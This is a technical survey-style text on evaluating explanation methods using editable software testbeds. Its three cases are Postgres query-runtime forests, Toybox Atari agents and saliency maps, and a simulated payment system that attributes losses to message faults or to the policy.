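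A made-up tree shows how TreeInterpreter and TreeExplainer differ. Suppose a query takes 10 seconds with no index and little memory, and 2 seconds in the other three cases. All four cases are equally common, so the average is 4 seconds. The tree splits on the index first, and on memory only if there is no index. For the slow query, the average rises from 4 to 6 seconds at the index split and from 6 to 10 seconds at the memory split. TreeInterpreter therefore attributes 2 seconds to the index and 4 to memory, while TreeExplainer attributes 3 to each.

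Griffon explains a difference between two runs by subtracting one set of scores from the other. Adding either memory or an index cuts the slow query's time from 10 seconds to 2.

| Change to the slow query | TreeInterpreter (index, memory) | TreeExplainer (index, memory) |
|---|---|---|
| More memory | 0, −8 | −2, −6 |
| Add an index | −4, −4 | −6, −2 |

When memory changes, TreeInterpreter attributes the whole change to memory, but when the index changes, its attributions don't show which feature changed. In both cases, TreeExplainer ranks the changed feature first but assigns a quarter of the change to a feature that stayed the same. The Shapley value of one feature depends on the values of the others, so subtracting two sets of Shapley values doesn't isolate what changed.

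Sharma and colleagues scored the methods in two ways. For the *implicit* measure, they took pairs of runs from the data that had the same covariates and differed in one setting, and checked whether the method ranked that setting first (top-1) or among the first three (top-3). For the *explicit* measure, they changed one setting in each row of the test data and passed the new row to the forest. The table shows how often each method ranked the changed setting first.

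| Changed setting | Implicit, TreeExplainer | Implicit, TreeInterpreter | Explicit, TreeExplainer | Explicit, TreeInterpreter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indexes | 85% | 68% | 81% | 80% |
| Page-cost estimate | 46% | 82% | 55% | 82% |
| Working memory | 62% | 79% | 46% | 83% |
| Average | 64% | 76% | 61% | 82% |

The top-3 averages for TreeExplainer were 88% on the implicit measure and 86% on the explicit one, compared with 96% and 97% for TreeInterpreter. TreeInterpreter was about 60 times faster, taking 0.058 seconds per query instead of 3.44. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the theoretical guarantees of Shapley values did not improve accuracy here.

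Both methods did far better than chance. *Evaluating Causal Discovery Algorithms with Software Systems* (UMass, 2020), the data's download page, lists three settings and ten covariates for Postgres. If the forest used all thirteen, guessing would put the changed setting first 8% of the time and in the top three 23% of the time. But whenever a method left the changed setting out of its top three, it ranked at least one unchanged covariate above it, because there were only two other settings.

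According to Sharma and colleagues, TreeExplainer tended to rank indexing first even when another setting had changed. The made-up tree suggests this may happen because indexing has a strong effect that depends on the other settings, so TreeExplainer assigns it part of their effect. The tree also suggests why TreeInterpreter, which has trouble with features near the top of a tree, did worst on indexing in the implicit measure. Both explanations are guesses, because the study doesn't report where in the trees the settings appear.

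The test is easier than the real task because anyone who has both rows can find the changed setting by comparing them, whereas two real jobs may differ in many ways. The test also assumes that every change of a setting matters. If more memory makes no difference to a small query, the correct attribution for memory is zero, but a method that reports zero loses a point for not ranking memory first. An evaluator could have used the measured runtimes to find and exclude such cases.

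### When the model is wrong about the software

Both explanation methods describe the forest, and the forest is only a model of Postgres. An engineer who wants to speed up a query needs to know about Postgres. Suppose more memory cuts a query's measured runtime by $s = 400$ milliseconds, but the forest's prediction falls by only $m = 20$. If an explanation credits memory with a saving of $\phi$, its error about the database has two parts:

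$$\phi - s = (\phi - m) + (m - s)$$

The term $\phi - m$ is the explainer's error about the forest, and $m - s$ is the forest's error about the database. An explainer that reports 20 milliseconds matches the forest exactly but is still wrong about the database by 380 milliseconds. One that reports 400 would be right about the database only because its error about the forest cancels the forest's error.

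The accuracy figures in the Postgres study don't separate these two errors. The implicit measure uses pairs of real runs, but its score depends only on how the explainer ranks the features, not on the measured runtimes. The explicit measure re-runs the forest, not Postgres. When a method fails to rank working memory first, it may have missed a setting the forest responds to, or the forest may hardly respond to memory. An evaluator could tell these apart from the data, since the forest's predictions for the two rows give $m$ and the recorded runtimes give $s$.

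Editing a row can also miss part of the memory setting's effect. The download page lists the number of temporary-table blocks found in the cache as a covariate, but the memory setting in the experiment also changes how much memory Postgres has for temporary tables, so it could change this number for any query that uses them. An edited row keeps the old number, so the forest would show at most the direct effect of memory, while a new run of Postgres would show the total effect.

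Sharma and colleagues also tested the explainers under favourable conditions. They trained the forest on a sample from the full experiment, where every kind of query ran under every setting, whereas a company would have to train on its logs. In the table of four subjects, a model trained only on the administrator's log, without adjusting for the covariate, predicts an effect of −0.693. The true mean effect is −0.495. Even a perfectly accurate explanation of this model would give −0.693, so improving the explainer can't remove the error. Biased subsampling would let researchers measure how much this error grows with the bias, but the study didn't use it.

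Which error matters depends on what the user wants to know. Someone who has to justify the forest's predictions needs a small $\phi - m$, even if the forest is wrong about Postgres. An engineer tuning the database cares only about the total error and, where it is practical to rerun the query with the setting changed, can measure $s$ directly without any model or explainer.

Jensen's group has continued to use software mainly to test estimates of effects. Pruthi and Jensen (2024), in *Compositional Models for Estimating Causal Effects*, treat a database query as a tree of operations, such as scanning, sorting and joining tables. They estimate how a change in memory affects each operation and combine the estimates to predict its effect on the whole query. This can work for queries that combine familiar operations in new ways. In a second system, for matrix calculations, one operation accounts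 for most of the outcome, and the method did about as well as treating each job as a single unit. Data on individual operations could also help to test the explanation that a particular sort or join made a query slow. But an operation's logged time can differ from the time the query would save without it, and measuring that saving would require changing the query plan and running the query again.

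## Atari games whose internal state can be edited

A program that plays a video game makes thousands of decisions, each of which changes the situation it faces next, whereas a database query produces a single runtime. Researchers often use saliency maps to explain how such programs play. David Jensen's group, which ran the database experiments, also built a testbed for checking these explanations.

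The game-playing programs are *agents* trained by *reinforcement learning*. A neural network receives the screen image and chooses a joystick action, and training adjusts the network so that it collects more reward, usually points. In Breakout, the agent moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Once the agent has cleared a whole column, the ball can pass through this "tunnel" and knock out many bricks from above. Researchers have often written that trained agents dig tunnels on purpose.

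### Toybox

Agents usually train on an emulator that runs the original Atari programs. In Breakout, the emulator's memory holds the positions of the ball and the bricks, but an experimenter would have to work out which bytes store them. *ToyBox* (Foley, Tosch and colleagues, 2018) describes a new version of Breakout that lets an experimenter export the state of a game at any moment, change it and restart from there. Versions of the maze game Amidar and of Space Invaders followed.

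Toybox imitates the original games but doesn't reproduce them exactly. In *Toybox*, Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) trained ten agents with each of three algorithms on both versions of each game. The agents' scores and rankings were roughly alike across the two versions, except in Space Invaders, where Toybox has only the first level.

With Toybox, a researcher can test the claim that an agent aims at tunnels without relying on a saliency map. For every brick in the wall, Foley and colleagues removed the rest of its column, so that only that brick blocked a tunnel. They then ran 30 trials and measured how long the agent took to hit the brick. An agent that aims at tunnels should hit the brick quickly wherever it is, but the median time ranged from 17 to 400 steps. An agent trained for 10 million steps tended to send the ball to the right side of the screen, and one trained for 50 million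 steps sent it to the centre column, whichever column was nearly open.

### From game state to action

At each step, the game draws its internal state $s$ as an image $I = F(s)$. The network turns the image into numbers $z(I)$, one for each possible action. The agent uses these numbers to pick an action, which changes the state. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) distinguish three kinds of intervention by whether they change the game state or only the image, and by whether they alter the concept that an explanation is about.

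| Intervention | Pixels change | Game state changes | Concept changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | yes | no | no | Adding noise that people can't see but that changes the network's output |
| Semantics-preserving | yes | yes | no | Reflecting the scene across a line of symmetry |
| Fat-hand | yes | yes | yes | Teleporting the player to a new position |

The term *fat-hand*, from work on causal models, describes an intervention meant to change one thing that also changes others. Teleporting the player, for example, also changes its distance from every enemy. How an edit is classified depends on which concept is considered. Shifting the bricks sideways preserves the tunnel but changes where it lies relative to the paddle.

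### Why blurring and moving give different answers

Saliency methods intervene on the image. Atrey and colleagues tested a derivative method (Jacobian saliency), a blurring method (perturbation saliency) and a method that covers whole objects with the background colour (object saliency). If $I_p$ is the image with a blur at position $p$, the blurring method gives that position the score

$$S_p(I) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert z(I) - z(I_p) \rVert^2$$

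This measures how the network's outputs change when the detail at $p$ disappears. But no state of the game looks like the blurred frame, so the method is open to the same objection as putting a grey square on a photograph.

With Toybox, the experimenter intervenes one step earlier, on the game state. They move an enemy, which changes $s$ to $s'$, and compare $z(F(s'))$ with $z(F(s))$. The image changes both where the enemy was and where it is now, and is still one the game can draw. Moving an enemy therefore measures what the agent would do if the enemy were elsewhere, whereas blurring it measures how much the network's outputs depend on those pixels.

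A hypothetical network has a single output that is 1 when the displayed score is even, −1 when it is odd and 0 when it is too blurred to read. Blurring the score always changes the output by 1, so the score's saliency is ½ in every frame. Raising the score by one point reverses the output's sign. The saliency map correctly shows that the score matters, but not how it affects the output.

*Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning (2022)* lists conditions under which its causal measure of a feature's importance equals a saliency-style score: the feature must not cause other state features, the agent must choose its actions without randomness, and no outside factors may play a part. These conditions often fail. A car's velocity, for example, affects its position.

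### Claims without experiments

Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers that cited the main saliency map methods and found 46 claims about agents in 11 of them. All 46 claims equated salient areas with the agent's focus, and 40 also proposed explanations of its behaviour. Only 3 came with further experimental evidence. In one of those, the maps suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorized its route, so the researchers who made the claim put an extra pellet beside the route, and the agent did not eat it.

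Some of the claims were impossible to test. One stated that an agent saw a diver in a submarine game but had "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is hard to think of an observation that would refute this. Atrey and colleagues therefore recommend that a claim state which things are salient, what the agent has therefore learned to represent, and what behaviour results. They tested three such claims on agents trained with the A2C algorithm.

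### Moving the tunnel

In a frame from Breakout, the blurring method gave high saliency to a tunnel on the right. Atrey and colleagues reasoned that if the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, the tunnel should stay salient wherever it was. To test this, they reflected the wall of bricks, then reflected the ball and paddle as well. They also shifted the bricks sideways by different amounts, with the ball and paddle either in their original places or at the far left.

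The saliency grew weaker when the bricks shifted left and stronger when they shifted right, rather than moving with the tunnel. Reflecting the scenes did not produce mirrored saliency maps. The original pattern therefore depended at least partly on where the tunnel was on the screen, and neither the tunnel's presence nor its position relative to the ball and paddle could explain it.

### Changing the displayed score

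In Amidar, the agent must cover every passage of a maze while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player. Because the game is deterministic, a given score tends to appear at the same point on the route, so the agent might use the score to decide where to go next.

Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways, took 50 samples and followed the first 1,000 steps of each game. Reward fell by different amounts, typically because the agent died early, while the saliency of the score stayed close to what it was over the course of the unedited game. The table shows the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency.

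| Change to the displayed score | Object saliency | Blurring | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | not reported |
| Random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed at a number from 0 to 200 | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Starts at 3,000 and falls by 1 to 20 per step | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

All of these correlations are weak, and even the largest in the object column accounts for only 7.5% of the variance. The paper's main text reports that all but one of the object correlations are insignificant, but its appendix reports that only the one for the fixed score is. Neither version deserves much weight, because the p-values match a calculation that treats the 1,000 steps as independent, and total reward barely changes from one step to the next. The study also set saliency to zero after an agent's death, so some of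 the change in saliency comes from games that had ended.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency doesn't determine behaviour, and the even-and-odd network shows that this can be true even of a perfectly accurate map. Their experiment supports the maps in one respect, since changing the score, which the maps marked as important, hurt the agent's play. The drop in reward is also what one would expect if the agent used the score to find its way, so the experiment does little to refute that idea. Some of the drop may have another cause, because the score never falls in normal play.

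### Moving the enemies

The third claim was that the agent watches for nearby enemies, because enemies close to the player seemed more salient. Atrey and colleagues recorded 1,000 frames of ordinary play and measured each enemy's distance from the player by adding the horizontal and vertical distances. They then moved salient enemies closer and farther away and measured the saliency again.

With object saliency, ordinary play showed no consistent relationship between an enemy's distance and its saliency across the five enemies. The paper states that the other two methods showed no correlation either, but its appendix shows that with the blurring method, all five enemies were somewhat more salient when they were closer, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32 and very small p-values. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations were between −0.13 and 0.13, and only one of the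 five was significant.

The association in the log seems to disappear under intervention. It may have arisen because enemies tend to be near the player in particular parts of the maze. But the second experiment was smaller, with about 115 frames for one enemy, judging by the reported correlation and p-value. A sample of that size would miss a correlation of −0.19 almost half the time, so distance may still have a weak effect.

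Amidar gives an agent little reason to track its distance from enemies. The enemies appear to follow fixed loops, which Toybox stores as lists of positions, so if an experimenter moves an enemy, it jumps back to the next position on its list. Tosch and colleagues replaced the loops with other rules, such as chasing the player on sight, and concluded that agents may have memorized the enemies' paths rather than learned to avoid them. In a harder test, enemies started close to the player, and the agent did surprisingly well by using a button that lets it jump past them. Without the button, it died quickly under every rule except the fixed loops.

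### What a changed map can refute

The tunnel experiment relies on Atrey and colleagues' assumption that an agent's learned behaviour should stay the same under changes that preserve the meaning of a scene. They expect saliency to stay the same too. A person would treat a tunnel on the left like one on the right, but an agent might not. The agents that Foley and colleagues tested sent the ball to particular places regardless of what the bricks looked like.

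Two more made-up networks show why this matters. The first outputs 2 if there is a gap at the right edge of the wall and 0 otherwise. The second outputs 2 if there is a gap anywhere. We assume that blurring a gap makes it look closed.

| | Saliency of a gap on the right | Saliency of the same gap moved to the left |
|---|---|---|
| First network | 2 | 0 |
| Second network | 2 | 2 |

All four values are correct. With only the original frame, a reader can't tell the networks apart and might conclude that both look for tunnels. Moving the gap shows that this is wrong for the first network. The map changed because the network's sensitivity to the pixels changed, so the result isn't evidence against the map.

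The result in Breakout is like that of the first network, but the agent might respond to tunnels everywhere while the saliency method detects this only on the right. The map would then be wrong and the human claim true. A changed map alone can't rule this out. The tests by Foley and colleagues make it less likely, because they measured where the ball went, but their agents had learned with a different algorithm. The Breakout experiment does refute the inference from "the tunnel is salient in this frame" to "the agent aims at tunnels", because that inference requires the saliency to follow the tunnel.

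None of the three experiments compares a map with an independent measurement of the network's sensitivity to pixels. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning (2021)* similarly describes the finding as evidence that maps alone can lead people to incorrect inferences.

### Do the maps track the pixels?

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) tested saliency maps against the network instead of against human claims. They compared five methods on 1,000 states from each of four Atari games. They criticized the earlier experiments because people had to inspect the maps by eye, both to form hypotheses and to check them.

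In their first test, Huber and colleagues replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change a lot. The blurring method's map changed comparatively little when the output layer became random, although this layer influences the action most directly. The cause was the method's formula, which adds up changes over all actions. When they counted only the chosen action, the map depended much more on the output layer. Blurring was one of the methods Atrey and colleagues used, but their experiments could not have found this fault.

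The second test, the insertion test, started from a fully obscured image, and its results depended on how the image was obscured. For Ms. Pac-Man, maps made by covering patches in black scored 3.08 when the test also used black, compared with 0.53 for random maps. When the test used random colours instead, they scored 0.54, worse than the 0.85 for random maps. Maps made with grey patches did well when the test used random colours and poorly when it used black. The scores varied widely from state to state, but the pattern suggests that each map measures sensitivity to one way of hiding pixels.

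The outcome also depended on which output the test measured. These networks estimate how much reward each action will bring, which combines the value of the current situation with the advantage of one action over another. A method called SARFA did best when the test measured the advantage. None of the SARFA maps the researchers examined highlighted the displayed score, while maps from all the other methods regularly did. A high score can indicate a good situation without favouring any action, so a highlighted score does not by itself mean that the agent uses it to choose actions.

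### Predictions from maps that held up

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning (2025)* reports that most saliency experiments in reinforcement learning use Atari games, and it refers readers to Atrey and colleagues for a detailed analysis of saliency maps. Some later studies add the experiments that most of the 46 claims lacked.

In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) added up the saliency of all the pixels in each object and averaged it over 50 frames. In Breakout, the bricks received about 60% of the total saliency in agents trained with the DQN and QR-DQN algorithms, and about 20% in agents trained with A2C and PPO. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all of their reward, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing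 the score display and the wall had no measurable effect on either group.

The maps therefore predicted which agents would fail. They predicted dependence on the appearance of the bricks, which is close to what a map measures, and not a strategy such as aiming at tunnels. But the percentages don't estimate how much reward an agent will lose after a change, because a share of 20% came with no measurable loss.

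In another test, Beylier and colleagues trained agents on a version of Pong with a second ball that never earned a reward. The agents' maps still gave this ball some saliency. When the researchers offered the agents a choice between the balls in 100 trials each, the agents mostly went for the ball with the higher saliency but sometimes went for the unrewarded one. Swapping the balls' colours did not affect the choice.

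Saliency maps can also help find programming errors, which does not require drawing conclusions about an agent's strategy. In *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) describe developing an agent for a submarine game. The agent already scored over 3,000 points, but the maps looked chaotic for the part of the network that estimates the value of the situation. The researchers inspected that part and found two programming errors that they would not have noticed from the score. They used the maps only to decide where to look, and could confirm the errors in the code.

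Toybox's main weakness as a testbed is that it has only three games, none of them an exact copy of the Atari original. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, rebuilt the console in software. Their two versions match a reference emulator in every byte of memory and every pixel on all 64 games tested. They can also calculate derivatives of the screen with respect to memory, but these derivatives come from a smoothed version of the machine, so they are attributions that still need checking against the effects of actual changes to memory. The memory is also unlabelled, as in the original console, so an experimenter who wants to move an enemy must first find which of the 128 bytes hold its position.

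## A simulated payment system with repairable message faults

Unlike an Atari agent, which sees the screen exactly as the game draws it, many programs act on reports that may be late or missing. When such a program makes a costly mistake, the cause may be its own decision or the reports it received. CausalLoss-Fin, a single-author preprint from September 2026, tests whether attribution methods can distinguish these causes. It uses a simulated online shop where an experimenter can repair any faulty message and run the case again.

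### Four records of one order

*FinalityBench* (Sharma, 2026) describes a simulation in which each case is one order whose payment is still pending. The payment processor, the shop's ledger, its order software and the bank feed each keep a record of the order. A hidden log records what really happened, and the four systems get this information only through messages. A message can arrive late, twice, out of order or not at all. A ledger entry can also be half posted, and a system can show an old reading.

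A *policy* reads these systems and decides whether to ship the goods, refund the customer, hand the case to a human analyst or do something else. The policies in CausalLoss-Fin are fixed procedures with no randomness, and four of them matter here. The optimistic policy ships as soon as the ledger shows any sign of payment. The rule-based policy checks the systems on a schedule. The ReAct loop alternates between reading the systems and deciding, like many language-model agents, but contains no language model. The *finality gate* does nothing irreversible until a query called the *probe* confirms the outcome. The probe reads the hidden log directly, so message faults can't affect it, but it returns "unknown" until the payment has gone through or failed.

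In one kind of case, the payment goes through 300 seconds into the simulation, but the messages to the processor and the order software get lost, so the processor keeps showing the payment as pending. The policy takes over at 120 seconds and must ship by 600 seconds. The bank feed shows the money at 360 seconds, and the probe would confirm the payment from 300 seconds on.

Sharma grades each case by the shop's monetary loss, measured as the gap between its final position and that of a reference given in advance when and how the payment will resolve. Sharma assumes that the goods cost the shop 60% of their price, a dispute costs $25 and an analyst costs $18. Across 45 combinations of different costs, the finality gate always beat the other practical policies, but the full ranking of nine policies stayed the same in only 20.

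### Repairing one message

An outcome depends only on the case, the random seed, the policy and the delivery schedule, which records when each message reaches each system. An experimenter can keep the case, seed and policy fixed and edit the schedule so that one lost message arrives on time. The policy runs live during the re-run and may act differently, so the change in outcome is the total effect of the repair. One re-run is enough because nothing else can change the outcome.

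This exactness requires care. Sharma's simulator at first drew random numbers only for the systems that would receive a message. It reports a successful payment to four systems but a failed one to only one, so changing the outcome also changed which later messages had faults. Sharma built 45 pairs of cases meant to look identical at the moment of decision, but only one pair passed the check until this and related errors were fixed. CausalLoss-Fin edits a finished schedule, so it needs no new random draws.

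It also treats each faulty message as a separate cause. Pooling the faults by family, so that all lost messages count as one cause, failed on 199 of 240 episodes. With every family active, message loss affects an average of 2.26 deliveries per episode, so repairing "message loss" restores harmless messages along with the one that mattered. Faults from two families can also affect the same message, which makes it unclear when the message should arrive if only one fault is repaired.

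### Dividing the loss between faults and policy

Let $L(\pi, F)$ be the loss of policy $\pi$ under the faults $F$ that occurred, and $L(\pi, \emptyset)$ its loss after an experimenter has repaired every message. Let $\rho$ be the finality gate, which serves as the reference policy because it is the strongest one that a real shop could run. Then

$$L(\pi,F) = \bigl[L(\pi,F)-L(\pi,\emptyset)\bigr] + \bigl[L(\pi,\emptyset)-L(\rho,\emptyset)\bigr] + L(\rho,\emptyset)$$

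The equation always holds because each subtracted quantity is added back in the next term. The first bracket is the *infrastructure effect*, the extra loss the faults cause under this policy. The second is the *policy differential*, the extra loss from using this policy instead of the gate when all messages arrive properly. The last term is the *residual*, the loss that remains with the gate when all messages arrive properly.

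The infrastructure effect is negative when faults reduce the loss. The optimistic policy ships at the first sign of payment, so a missing message can stop it from sending goods that nobody will pay for. In cases where the payment failed permanently, the infrastructure effect was −86% of the total loss of the three policies other than the gate, and the policy differential was 184%. The policy differential can also be negative when the outcome will arrive only after the shipping deadline, because a policy that ships without waiting for it may get paid, while the gate waits and loses the sale. Since these terms can be negative, the three terms add up to the loss but can't be read as shares of it.

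The split also depends on which change comes first. CausalLoss-Fin repairs the messages and then replaces the policy, but an analyst could replace the policy first. The gate's loss was the same in every fault condition that Sharma tested, so once the gate is in place, repairing messages saves nothing. The table gives mean losses in dollars, calculated from the reported percentages and rounded. The residual is $31 in every row.

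| Policy | Mean loss | Messages repaired first: faults, policy | Policy replaced first: faults, policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 167 | −11, 147 | 0, 135 |
| Rule-based | 214 | 160, 22 | 0, 182 |
| ReAct loop | 134 | 80, 23 | 0, 103 |
| Finality gate | 31 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

For the rule-based policy, faults account for 75% of the loss when it is calculated in one order and none of it in the other. Both calculations are exact. The first suits a team that can fix the messaging system, and the second suits a team that can only change the policy. CausalLoss-Fin says that an agent facing a lost settlement message never had a chance, which is too strong, since every policy could have used the probe and the gate handled every such case correctly. The paper does acknowledge that a stronger reference policy would move loss from the residual to the policy differential.

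### Two faults and one loss

In one episode, the ReAct loop handles a $24.99 order. The payment goes through, but the message to the processor is lost, and six other faults are present. The loop checks the processor repeatedly, then stops and calls in an analyst. The shop ends $28 behind the reference, which matches the $10 it would have earned on the sale plus $18 for the analyst.

Only the lost message and a reordering in the bank feed, two of the seven faults, contributed to the loss. Neither would have caused it without the other. Such causes are *conjunctive*, and measuring them by removing one at a time counts the loss twice. Repairing either fault saves the whole $28, so the single-removal effects add up to $56. The single-addition effects are both zero. The Shapley value assigns $14 to each of these two faults and nothing to the other five.

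If either fault alone had been enough, the loss would have been overdetermined and the single effects would have been reversed.

| | Both faults needed | Either fault enough |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by repairing each fault alone | $28, $28 | $0, $0 |
| Shapley values | $14, $14 | $14, $14 |
| Minimal repair | Either message | Both messages |
| Minimal cause of the loss | Both faults | Either fault |

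CausalLoss-Fin calls the minimal repair a *minimal sufficient set*, meaning a set of messages whose repair removes the loss only if every message in the set is repaired. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) instead defines a "sufficient explanation" as a minimal set of obstacles that makes a system crash when all the others are removed, which corresponds to the last row of the table. An engineer can use the repair set to see what to fix, while a tester can use the explanation in the last row to reproduce the failure.

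There can be several minimal sets of either kind. When both faults are needed, a search that stops at the first successful repair finds only one of the two faulty messages. A complete search would find every cause, according to a result about diagnosing faulty devices in *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026). A component is a cause exactly when it belongs to some minimal diagnosis, and the other members of that diagnosis are the conditions under which it makes a difference. By analogy, each of two overdetermining messages is a cause because repairing it helps once the other is repaired. In a similar case in *AUDITA* (2026), two planning programs each produced the same unsafe plan. AUDITA identifies the pair as the cause and assigns each program half the responsibility.

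The $14 for the reordered message is puzzling because reordering changed no policy's decisions in Sharma's tests, whether it was the only fault family or one of six. Yet here, repairing one reordered message saves $28. The repair may also undo something else, such as a delay to the same message. If so, the saving was measured correctly, but it is misleading to attribute it to reordering alone.

Interactions between faults were common. In 27.8% of 320 episodes with infrastructure loss and no planted causes, the savings from single repairs did not add up to the whole infrastructure effect (95% interval 23.3% to 32.3%), and the mean gap was $76.73. In 5.6% of the episodes, no single repair saved anything, although repairing everything did. Sharma also found interactions between families of faults. For the rule-based policy, message loss alone cost an average of $77.28 and delay alone $25.71,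 but together they cost $89.81, which is $13.18 less than their sum. When the policy has already missed one message, a delay to another adds less to the loss. These rates depend on how often the simulator creates faults, so they are not estimates for real shops.

### Testing methods on planted causes

CausalLoss-Fin tests attribution methods on 545 episodes with planted causes. The loss results from one faulty message in 169 episodes, two conjunctive faults in 126, two overdetermining faults in 70 and the agent's own decision in 180. The episodes with faulty messages also contain *distractors*, which are faults that the author verified to be harmless. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which each method named a correct cause and the average number of re-runs it needed in a test of repairs.

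| Method | Single | Conjunctive | Overdetermined | Agent | Re-runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blame the last action | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 1.0 |
| Blame the first late or missing message | 7 | 13 | 53 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Change agent actions only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 70.5 |
| Repair one message at a time | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 8.4 |
| Change one action or message at a time | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 78.0 |
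| Minimal sufficient set | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2.3 |
| Shapley values | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 280.1 |

Repairing one message at a time works perfectly except when two faults overdetermine the loss, meaning that either alone would cause it. In those episodes it always fails. This follows from arithmetic, so the small sample of 70 episodes doesn't weaken the result. The sample does exaggerate how often the failure would occur, because overdetermined episodes make up 19% of the planted infrastructure episodes but only 5.6% of the episodes that arose without planting.

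The rule that selects the first late or missing message as the cause uses no causal information. The author says it scored 53% on overdetermined episodes because two answers are correct, but a distractor may come first. Conjunctive episodes also have two correct answers, yet the rule scored only 13% on them, so something else must differ between the two groups.

An engineer who only wants to stop the loss doesn't need Shapley values. A search for a minimal set takes little computation because it can stop once a repair works, while exact Shapley values for seven faults require 128 schedules. CausalLoss-Fin calculates the values exactly for up to thirteen messages and estimates them by sampling when there are more, with an error of at most 1.88%.

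The method that changes only agent actions attributed $114,383.40 of infrastructure loss to the agent across the 365 planted episodes in which messages were at fault. The test of repairs starts from a different total, $82,488.60 of infrastructure loss. Repairing one message at a time recovered 82.4% of this loss, repairing minimal sets recovered all of it, and the agent-only method recovered none. The second total must come from a different set of episodes, because single repairs would fully fix 295 of the 365 episodes (80.8%), the ones that aren't overdetermined, but the reported share of episodes fully fixed is 81.1%.

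### A cause missing from the model

The agent-only method replaces each of the agent's actions with seven alternatives and re-runs the case. For the $28 episode, it attributes the whole $28 to the agent's failure to ship at the first step. The measured effect is correct, since shipping at once would have saved the money. But at that step nobody could know that the payment would go through. In Sharma's pairs of identical-looking cases, one payment later succeeds and the other fails. The optimistic policy lost an average of $113.07 when the payment succeeded and $393.99 when it failed, so shipping early is good advice only if the outcome is already known.

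The agent-only method can't identify a lost message as the cause because its model of the case has no variable for one. It therefore attributed the fault to the agent in all 365 infrastructure episodes. Its choice between agent and infrastructure was correct in 33% of all episodes, exactly as often as always choosing the agent. More re-runs would make its estimates of the effects of actions more precise, but they wouldn't add the missing variable.

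The test counts only repairs to messages, so the method's failure to recover any of the loss is limited evidence against it. In the $28 episode, following its advice would have recovered the full loss. This baseline is also weaker than some published methods because it is restricted to actions. *Causal Agent Replay*, for example, can replace a tool's result, though correcting one reading isn't the same as repairing the message behind all later readings.

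Other work on agents considers the environment as a possible cause of failure from the start. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises ruling out the evaluation program and the execution environment before blaming an agent, since a broken dependency or an unreliable test can make a correct action look wrong. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes a benchmark that plants ten kinds of faults in an agent's tools and communications and includes a fault-free run of every input for comparison. *ReplayRCA*, by contrast, excludes runs that ended in infrastructure errors. That makes sense for a benchmark about correcting an agent's actions, but it means the benchmark can't test whether a diagnosis should have blamed the infrastructure.

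CausalLoss-Fin also has missing variables. When the outcome arrives after the shipping deadline, repairing messages doesn't help, and 95% of the loss in these cases ends up in the residual. A later deadline would presumably prevent much of this loss, but the model can't change the deadline. The author also notes that faults in this simulation harm the shop only by distorting what the agent sees. A system in which a fault moves money directly would need more variables. The menu has only seven actions, and adding a better one would raise the measured effect of the agent's decision.

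### Explainers that can query the oracle

Two methods in the table are right every time because they repair messages and re-run the case, which is also how an experimenter verifies a planted cause. They could fail only through a programming error or a search that stopped too early. The search for minimal sets considered at most three messages, but this limit never mattered here. Where it does matter, *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating failures in systems of several agents, recommends reporting that the search found no cause within its limit and never treating that result as proof of innocence.

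Zhou and Shah (2022) describe the general problem in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*. They call a metric *solvable* if it is possible to search directly for the explanation that scores best on it. One of their metrics compares an explanation's ranking of the words in a sentence with the changes in a classifier's output when each word is deleted separately. Occlusion reports these same changes, so its rank correlation was 1.000 by definition, compared with 0.527 for LIME. Deleting any one of the adjectives in "This movie is great, superb and beautiful" may not change the output, in which case occlusion gives all three no credit and still scores perfectly.

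Zhou and Shah also built an explainer that searches for the best score on a pair of deletion metrics. It scored 0.720 on the combined metric, compared with 0.649 for LIME, the best existing method. They then tested it on classifiers trained to rely on planted words. When the planted words replaced common words throughout the text, 60% of the explainer's top-ranked words were correct, while SHAP's figure was 65%. The explainer could not optimize this score because it had no access to the list of planted words. Zhou and Shah call such a list *privileged information*, like the correct labels withheld from a classifier during a test.

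In CausalLoss-Fin, a method that is allowed to re-run the system can work out the planted causes, even though they are nominally privileged information. The comparison still shows which repairs are worth testing. The method that repairs one message at a time also had full access to the oracle, but it missed every overdetermined cause because it never tested repairing two messages together. The amount of re-running each method needed is also informative, since an engineer with a similar system could use the same search. But the perfect scores don't show that minimal sets or Shapley values would work for someone who has only a log.

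*ReplayRCA* uses re-runs only for scoring, so a diagnosing model can't test its replacement action before answering. The best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo, and 5 of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model. A similar test in the payment system would give a method the four systems' records and the policy's actions, and use repairs only to check the method's answer.

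### When the policy is a language model

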